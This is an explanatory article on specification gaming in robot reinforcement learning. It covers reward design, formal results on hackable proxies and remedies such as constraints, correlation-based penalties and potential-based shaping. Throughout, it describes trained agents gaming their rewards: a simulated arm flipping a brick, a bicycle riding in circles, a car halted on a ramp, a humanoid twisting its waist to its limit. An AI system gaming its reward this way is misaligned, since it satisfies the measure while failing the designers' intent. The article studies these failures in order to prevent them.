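# Single-number rewards and specification gaming in robot learning, and whether separate objectives reduce it

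## How robots are trained with rewards, and what it means to game one

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the objective a designer wrote down but fails to achieve what the designer intended. In robotics it occurs mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Designers usually care about several things, such as finishing the job quickly and not breaking anything, and they commonly add the scores for these into one number. Robots trained this way sometimes raise the number without doing the job, and sometimes do the job but break things. One family of remedies keeps the objectives separate instead of adding them, and how much this helps depends on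 which of these failures occurs.

### A robot arm as a learning problem

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints, to pick up a small red block. Every 40 milliseconds the arm receives an observation: a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from a camera on its wrist, the positions and velocities of its joints, whether the gripper is holding something, the height of its hand, and its own previous action. It responds with an action, a list of eight numbers. In the version that worked best, seven of them set joint velocities and the eighth opens or closes the gripper. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network.

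The observation is only part of the state, which is the full condition of the arm and its surroundings at that moment. A block that the gripper hides from the camera is still part of the state.

The standard mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of one attempt is the discounted sum of its rewards:

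$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

A smaller γ puts more weight on immediate rewards and a larger one on later rewards, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Even a γ close to 1 can discount later rewards heavily if the robot makes many decisions a second. *CoorDex* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that walks up to objects and grasps them with a five-fingered hand, uses γ = 0.99 and 60 decisions a second. At that rate, a reward one second away gets about 55% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away gets about 5%.

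Azimi and colleagues trained in simulation using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that can learn from many simulated copies of the arm at once. After each batch of attempts, PPO estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected from that point. It makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, and it discourages large changes in any one update. Nothing in this procedure is specific to blocks or grasping, so only the reward defines the task. After training, the researchers moved the finished policy to a real arm.

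### What a manipulation reward contains

For the picking task, Azimi and colleagues score each moment with four components, each between 0 and 1, and add them with fixed weights:

$$g = 4\,g_{\text{pose}} + 8\,g_{\text{reach}} + 0.25\,g_{\text{no floor contact}} + 2\,g_{\text{lift}}$$

The first component grows as the block nears a target 20 centimetres above its starting position and stays upright. The second grows as the gripper nears the block. It contributes about 4.3 of its 8 points at 10 centimetres and about 7.2 at 2 centimetres. The third is 1 as long as nothing collides with the floor, and the fourth is 1 when the block is within 3 centimetres of the target height. This kind of sum is called a weighted sum.

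Closeness to the block carries four times the weight of a successful lift, even though it matters only as a step towards lifting. It is a shaping term, an extra reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and will hardly ever lift a block by accident, so a reward for lifting alone gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The robot-arm simulation toolkit robosuite lets users choose between a sparse reward and a shaped one. In its cube-lifting task, the sparse reward is 2.25 when the arm has lifted the cube and zero otherwise, while the shaped reward gives up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting.

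Shaping terms need care because an arm can collect them without going on to finish the task. Azimi and colleagues guard against this by rewarding the arm at a given step only if g exceeds its previous best in that attempt. Ignoring discounting, the rewards over an attempt add up to the best g reached minus the starting value, so an arm that parks its gripper beside the block earns no further reward for staying there.

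Rewards for harder tasks have many terms. In *CoorDex*, the reward for walking up to a bottle, grasping it and carrying it forward has 22. Bringing the hand close to the bottle has a weight of 50, lifting it 100, and full success 500. Each unwanted contact with the table that exceeds 5 newtons has a weight of −20, a fall −10, and abrupt changes of action −0.01. This mixture of progress terms and penalties recurs across the field. *HANDFUL* (2026), on grasping with a robot hand, combines weighted rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting with a weighted collision penalty. BEHAVIOR's *grasp_reward*, a ready-made reward function from Stanford, combines grasping and distance rewards with penalties for large actions and collisions. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the general form as weighted terms for task progress and weighted penalties that discourage unsafe behaviour.

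All of these rewards are scalar, meaning the robot receives a single number at each step. In their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether such a number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". A vector reward instead has several numbers at each step, one per objective, which are kept separate. The four components of the block-lifting reward form a vector until the designer multiplies them by their weights and sums them. After that, no one can tell from g alone whether a change came from the gripper or the floor.

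A cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that measures harm or risk, such as collisions or excessive force. *CoorDex* includes table contacts as a penalty in the reward sum. They would be a cost if the program counted them separately instead of weighting them and adding them to the sum. Constrained training maximises the reward while keeping the expected total of each cost under a limit.

### Proxies, and what counts as gaming

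A computer cannot directly check whether a hand has a secure hold on a bottle, but it can check distances and forces. *CoorDex* therefore treats the bottle as grasped when the fingertips are on average less than 10 centimetres from it and at least two fingertip sensors, including the thumb's, read more than 1 newton. This is a proxy, a computable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Usually the proxy matches the designer's goal, and the robot learns to grasp. But training optimizes the proxy, so a behaviour that satisfies it without a secure hold receives the same reward.

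Designers now often leave this judgment to a reward model, a learned system that assesses success or progress from camera images and supplies the reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods in which a large pretrained model contributes to the evaluation, in place of success criteria and shaping terms written by hand for each task. The model's output is also a proxy, and it is less transparent than hand-written criteria.

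In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the most common definition of the term: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. Newer papers on language models use the term reward hacking for the same idea. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), on programs that write software, describes it as earning high reward without completing the intended task, and explains that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would a real solution.

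Specification gaming, as defined, does not require cunning. The arm that flipped the block need not have represented the designer's wishes, let alone decided to evade them. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the algorithm, which did what an optimiser is supposed to do. They use "specification" broadly to cover the reward, the shaping terms and the training environment, so a bug in the simulator's physics counts as part of the specification whether or not the designer knew about it.

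### Failed learning and unsafe success

A robot can fail its task without gaming its reward. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of cases from the AI safety community, restricts the term "specification gaming" to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In practice, people don't always make this distinction.

Suppose a reward includes penalties for effort and jerky motion, and the trained robot stands still. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, call this reward hacking, since the robot satisfies some of its objectives and ignores the task. Their own experiments suggest that much of it is something else. They weighted a task reward and a set of penalties as

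$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

and trained simulated arms on four manipulation tasks. With w = 0.25, standard algorithms succeeded 62.1% of the time. When the researchers trained on the task reward first and brought in the penalties later, success rose to 97.6%. The final reward function was the same in both cases, and the average score on it went up too, from 0.282 to 0.349. So the reward had ranked the intended behaviour higher all along. The standard algorithms had not found it, because the penalties discouraged the exploration that would have led there.

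That is a failure to learn. From the outside it can look much like a fault in the reward, but one can distinguish the two by scoring the intended behaviour with the stated reward. If the intended behaviour would score higher than what the robot actually does, training failed to find it. If the robot's behaviour scores as high or higher, the reward is at fault. Freitag and colleagues also saw this second failure, with a mobile robot that had to drive to a goal. When they put the bonus for reaching the goal inside the weighted part of the reward, a policy that pursued only the behaviour terms and neglected the goal scored higher than one that reached it.

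The test is inconclusive in some cases. A loophole can earn a high reward but less than the best policy that does the task as intended, which makes it both a hack and a failure of search. With w = 0.75, success on the arm tasks fell to nearly zero under both training methods, which could mean that neither found the intended behaviour or that this behaviour no longer earned the most reward.

The distinction still matters in practice because better algorithms affect the two problems in opposite ways. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find the intended behaviour where the reward favours it, but also more likely to find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve.

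People also confuse gaming with doing the task unsafely, as when the arm puts the cup on the shelf but hits the shelf on the way. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They took existing simulated benchmarks, which record only whether the robot reached the goal, and checked the recorded motions against eight kinds of safety condition. These include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on how far the robot may shift an object that isn't part of the task, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object where spilling would matter.

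Of the eighteen policies the researchers tested on tabletop tasks, fifteen succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one safety condition in 18 to 28% of their episodes. In a simulated kitchen, between 38 and 56% of the successful episodes were unsafe, depending on the policy. These shares depend on where the safety limits are set, and the 5-millimetre limit is strict. A higher success rate also did not reliably indicate a safer policy. One model succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than another on the tabletop tasks but was less safe.

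In these episodes the measure of success was accurate but did not account for the harm. The same result can occur when a robot learns from a reward, either because the designer left the harm out or because they gave it too little weight to offset the gains from speed. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how broadly one reads "the intended outcome". A designer who wanted the cup on the shelf and the shelf intact did not get the intended outcome, so on a broad reading the robot that slams the cup down has gamed the specification. The narrower usage, which reserves the word for cases where the task itself goes undone, is more useful here because an inaccurate measure of success needs a different fix from a reward that omits or underweights a harm.

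### Four ways to place cups

A small invented example holds both problems at once. An arm places cups on a rack. A sensor counts the placements, and a second instrument records hard contacts, meaning knocks above some force limit. The arm has four behaviours open to it, with these results per minute:

| Behaviour | Placements the sensor counts | Real placements | Hard contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
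| Fast | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hovering | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Fast, Medium and Slow balance speed against harm differently. In Hovering, the arm exploits the measurement by holding its gripper where the sensor repeatedly registers a placement, although no cup reaches the rack.

Why does training a robot like this on a single number lead to behaviour like Hovering, or to more hard contacts than the designer would accept? If the designer keeps placements and contacts as separate objectives, which of these failures would that prevent?

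## Why maximising an incomplete reward goes wrong

A reward that counts placements leaves out hard contacts, and a reward that includes both still leaves out scratched glaze, noise and wear on the gripper. Any reward short enough to program omits something. To find out when an omission causes harm, theorists compare the programmed reward, called the proxy, with the true reward, an idealised score that ranks behaviour exactly as the designer would. Usually nobody can write down the true reward, but theorists can still prove results about how it relates to a proxy.

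### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

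so that switching from π to π′ improves one score and worsens the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true return. Ties do not count as disagreements.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0], the pair of rewards is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

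Now suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0]. The robot can raise this proxy only by cleaning more of those two rooms, and at most it stops cleaning the kitchen in exchange. The true total therefore never falls, so the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy ignores a third of what the owner wants.

A proxy that gets the values wrong can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. It scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1), although cleaning the kitchen is really worth more (3 versus 2.5).

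The harmless cases depend on the robot always or never cleaning a given room. Suppose the robot instead cleans each room with some probability, under the same [1, 1, 0] proxy. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom 95% of the time and never cleans the kitchen has an expected proxy return of 1.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. A policy that cleans those two rooms 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has expected returns of 1.8 and 2.8. The first policy has a slightly higher proxy return even though its true return is much lower.

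Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this nearly always happens. On the set of all stochastic policies, which are policies that choose actions with probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is linear. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Then

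$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. For each reward, return then rises fastest in the same direction from every point. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. When the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, taking that step from that policy leads to another policy in the set, so the rewards are hackable.

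Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies to the set of policies that score nearly the best possible proxy return, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both leave room for small variations in every direction. On a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies it ranked differently tie, just before their ranking would reverse. The altered reward is then unhackable without being equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result by requiring that the visit counts of the policies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward that tells them apart either agrees with the first or reverses it.

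Algorithms such as PPO improve a robot's neural network by adjusting its action probabilities continuously, so most robot learning falls into the less favourable of these two cases. But a proxy reward counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even a pair that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change but failed to wash the dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though there is no need to worry that a robot would happen to learn it. Their results also cover only finite sets of states and actions. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it does not establish how often a given proxy fails or how much harm follows.

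### How optimisation drives omitted attributes down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe conditions under which the harm is certain. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and people value having more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so not every combination is feasible. The robot's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L.

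Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easiest to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. With invented starting values, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, optimisation goes like this:

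| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement. A designer who checked the system only in the early phase would conclude that the proxy worked.

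The omitted attributes end at zero because lowering them frees some of the shared resource, which the robot can spend on raising the proxy. If well-being is still above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and increase revenue, so it has not yet maximised the proxy. The same argument works for any omitted attribute and any optimisation algorithm.

Ending at the minimum is not always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

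- The true utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- Raising any attribute uses up some of what is feasible for the others.
- The proxy stays fixed, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this, given some technical conditions.
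- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For the cup-placing arm, the shared resource is time. A gentle approach to the rack takes longer, so Fast scores higher than Medium and Slow under a reward that counts only placements. The theorem's prediction of unlimited losses fits a single arm at a rack poorly, because a broken cup can lose no more value and the arm gains nothing by disturbing objects that are not in its way. The argument about shared resources still applies wherever care takes time or effort.

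Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so any gain on a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. But the robot would need to know what those attributes are, and the designer did not mention them. In the second, people keep updating the proxy, each time including the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of the shared resource. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not waste resources. If the robot might waste resources, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

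### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In an early set of experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how trained agents respond to faulty proxies. They wrote nine of them for four simulated environments: controlling autonomous cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. In each case they also wrote down a true reward, trained on the proxy, and checked whether the true reward fell. They sorted the faults into three kinds:

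| Fault | Example from the traffic environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

In this scheme, omissions count as wrong concepts. For example, the pandemic proxy balanced health against the economy but ignored political cost. Nine proxies are too few to establish that wrong concepts are generally worse than wrong weights, but one would expect this pattern if a badly weighted objective keeps some influence and a missing one has none.

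The researchers then made the agents more capable, chiefly by giving their networks roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The change was abrupt on four of the nine proxies. In the traffic environment, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks let the autonomous car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

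Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues do not count this proxy among the five failures. Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks scored better on both rewards because they flew better. Even with this proxy, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without moving.

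### Proxies that correlate with the goal

In most of these cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the agents that hacked the proxy. Average speed is a good sign of short commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on this observation. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions encountered by a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

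This is looser than Skalse and colleagues' definition. Disagreements between the two rewards no longer matter in themselves, only a result worse than what the designer started with. It also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the new policy near the behaviour for which the correlation holds. Let Δ be a policy's improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

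$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is 0 if they behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. The bound holds only if the base policy at least sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

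Suppose r is 0.6 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.18. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −1, so the true reward might have fallen substantially despite the same proxy gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty for χ² from the proxy return. These are the true rewards it achieved in three of Pan and colleagues' environments, where values nearer zero are better:

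| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments. In traffic and glucose control, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic environment, where the proxy leaves out political cost, it achieved about 11%. The omission is a plausible explanation for the smaller improvement, but one environment is not enough to confirm it. Staying close to familiar behaviour limits the damage but gives the robot no information about the missing objective. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of the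 penalty, which a designer could not do in practice.

Later work has kept the definition and looked for stronger guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy, and proves that fully optimising the repaired reward never gives a worse result than the base policy, which it calls the reference policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards are compatible with one proxy and one value of r. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it:

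$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R)$$

where 𝓡ᵣ is the set of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. This looks like a contest between two learning systems, but they solved the inner problem exactly. The guarantee becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

For the two policies in the example above, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.18, and −0.79 instead of −1.

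Under the worst compatible reward in the traffic environment, Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored about −19,600 and the new method scored −268, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. The new method did worse on the actual true reward, with −750 against −666, though both beat the reference policy's −1,004. In the pandemic environment, the older method scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01, and the new one scored −11.01. Most of that gain came from a better estimate of χ². When Liu and colleagues kept the older objective but trained its χ² estimator more thoroughly, it reached −11.06.

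The method depends heavily on r, which the designer does not know. Liu and colleagues trained traffic policies with nine values of r between 0.1 and 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat the reference policy on the true reward. Choosing the value with the best worst-case score does not require the true reward, and it led to 0.3.

None of these experiments involves a robot arm, but the idea applies readily to one. When the robot places cups in ordinary ways, the sensor's count tracks real placements. Hovering breaks that correlation, but no human demonstrator would do it, so a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would discourage it. That protection weakens as the robot moves beyond what its demonstrators could do, and moving beyond them is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

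### What additional objectives can cover

A vector reward lets the designer add objectives without deciding how to trade them off. Liu and colleagues in effect tested this with a second version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and prepares the policy for the worst weights. When the list of features was right, the worst-case score was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both above the reference policy's 0. The researchers then recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, replacing speed with commuting time in traffic and adding political cost in the pandemic. The scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Preparing for every weighting of the listed features had not protected the policy against a missing feature. This version still earned the highest true reward in the pandemic environment, −9.90, so an incomplete list was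 better than none.

In the content recommender example too, including diversity raises the true utility, but well-being ends at 0 whether diversity is added to the proxy or given a separate limit. If the designers add it to the proxy, revenue, engagement and diversity each end at about 5.8, and the true utility rises from 14.1 to 17.3. If they instead require diversity to stay at 5 or above, revenue and engagement end at about 6.1, and the true utility rises to 17.2.

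Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion. They list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to pure reward maximisation, and a limit on hard contacts does shrink the set of policies available to the robot. But unless the limit leaves almost no freedom, the remaining set still allows small variations in every direction, so within it the proxy is as hackable as before with respect to anything else the designer values. Laidlaw and colleagues write that using constraints "simply shifts the difficulty of designing a reward function" to choosing constraints and weights. That is a fair criticism when it comes to omissions, but it doesn't settle whether people find it easier to choose a good limit than a good weight.

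A new objective also has to address the actual fault. A limit of 0.3 hard contacts per minute excludes Fast but not Hovering, which makes no hard contacts and still has the highest count of placements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not cover this failure, because its robot really does increase the attributes in the proxy. Hovering increases only the measured count, so fixing it requires a better measure of placement or another signal that shows the rack is empty.

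Designers can look for gaps systematically. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proposes an audit in which they list the qualities that matter for a task, estimate how much people value each one, and measure how strongly the reward responds to it, for example by changing one quality at a time. Comparing the two shows where an agent is likely to put in too much or too little effort. The audit covers only the qualities on the list, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives reasons to expect that list to have gaps. People writing contracts routinely leave out contingencies because it takes effort to foresee them, write them down and enforce them, and reward designers face similar difficulties.

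## Loopholes robots have found in hand-written rewards

Designers often discover a gap in a reward only when a trained robot exploits it. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind maintains the standard collection of such cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits each one to its original report. It had about 60 entries when Krakovna and colleagues wrote about it in 2020, many of them from video games and simulated creatures. Most of the cases below involve robots, and several come from a 2026 study of a simulated humanoid whose designer documented the faults in detail.

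Asking whether a separate safety cost would have prevented these loopholes is informative only for costs that a careful designer might have included beforehand, because a designer who already knows about a loophole can always write a cost that forbids it. Such costs would limit collisions, contact force, falls, joints pressed against their stops, and disturbance of other objects.

### A joint with no term of its own

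In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. The policy controls five joints in each leg and one at the waist. The reward was a weighted sum that included a penalty for turning the waist. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed this penalty because it came from the settings for a different robot, which turns at the hips.

The humanoid then kept its waist twisted to its 45-degree limit on every step. This problem was not visible in the training logs. The twisted policy had a higher average reward than a later, corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% against 5.3%), so an engineer choosing between them on these numbers would have picked the twisted one. The two reward figures are probably not strictly comparable, since the corrected reward presumably includes a waist term.

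Let q be the waist angle, and let g(q) be the sum of its incidental effects on the return, such as slightly better balance. With no waist term in the reward, the best angle is whichever one maximises g. If g rises even slightly across the joint's whole range, the maximum is at the mechanical stop. This is a single-joint case of the pattern Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found for omitted attributes.

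A penalty for leaving the neutral angle q₀ can pull the waist back. If the penalty is μ(q − q₀)², the best angle lies inside the range as long as

$$|g'(q)| < 2\mu\,(q_{\max} - q_0)$$

so the designer needs a μ that is large enough for an incentive they have not measured. In the final version, Bora gave the policy a target angle for the waist, up to 40 degrees either way and zero half of the time, and rewarded it for matching the target.

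A separate penalty for joints near their limits would have helped only partly. If it kept every joint at least 5 degrees from its limit, the slope of g would still favour twisting, so the waist would settle at 40 degrees instead of 45. That would protect the joint, but the robot would still walk with its body turned to one side.

### Progress rewards that a robot can collect without finishing

The best-known case in Krakovna's list, the arm that flipped a simulated Lego Duplo brick instead of stacking it, comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The arm did not learn the task when the researchers rewarded only the finished stack, so they added shaping terms. In the published version of the reward, the arm receives 0.125 when its fingers surround the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the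 table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

Popov and colleagues used the 3-centimetre condition as a proxy for grasping because they reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But in one earlier version, the program mistakenly measured the height of the brick's underside. The arm collected the grasping reward by turning the brick over, which raised the underside past the threshold without any grasping.

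The reward in this case was a fixed amount for raising the underside past the threshold, as Krakovna explained in a reply under the DeepMind post, although Krakovna and colleagues' account gives the impression that it grew with height. One reader had wondered why the arm did not then put the upturned brick on top of the other one. Doing so would have raised the underside further but would not have increased the reward.

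An attempt lasts 150 steps. With the published values, an arm that collected the grasping reward at every step would earn at most 37.5, whereas policies that stack reliably earn more than 100. If the earlier version used similar values, stacking always earned more than flipping, so the reward had a loophole, but training also failed to find the behavior that earned more.

Popov and colleagues mention two other unexpected behaviours. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. None of the three behaviours is dangerous, and an arm can turn a brick over gently enough to satisfy any reasonable limit on force.

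Removing the shaping terms did help. The researchers rewarded only a finished stack and started each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so the arm was often close to finishing. The robot then learned the task within a million steps in every training run. Removing the grasping term also removes any loophole in it, but this approach needs a demonstrator or an already trained policy to supply the starting points.

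An older case has a similar fault. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. In Krakovna's list, the bicycle circles the goal instead, which cannot be quite right, because a bicycle that stays at a constant distance from the goal earns no reward for approaching it.

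Klassen's lecture slides simplify the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal after the last. Each step has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a forward step earns 2 and a backward step still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

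### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this trap, and traced several well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack the right form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in states that look closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

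$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so the robot gains when it moves to a better state and loses when it moves back. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A forward step earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

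$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, or the attempt is so long that γ^T is negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking.

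*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any bonus without this form can make the wrong policy best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in question. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect as using the potential to set the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. The designer's guidance therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience.

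This would have removed the gain from flipping the brick. Suppose Φ is 0.25 whenever the underside is above 3 centimetres, and zero at the end of the attempt. The arm gains reward when it flips the brick but loses the same discounted amount by the end, even though the program still measures from the wrong point. Azimi and colleagues' rule, which rewards only a new best score within the attempt, also prevents an arm from earning reward repeatedly for the same progress. Unlike a potential, it subtracts no reward when the arm drops the block.

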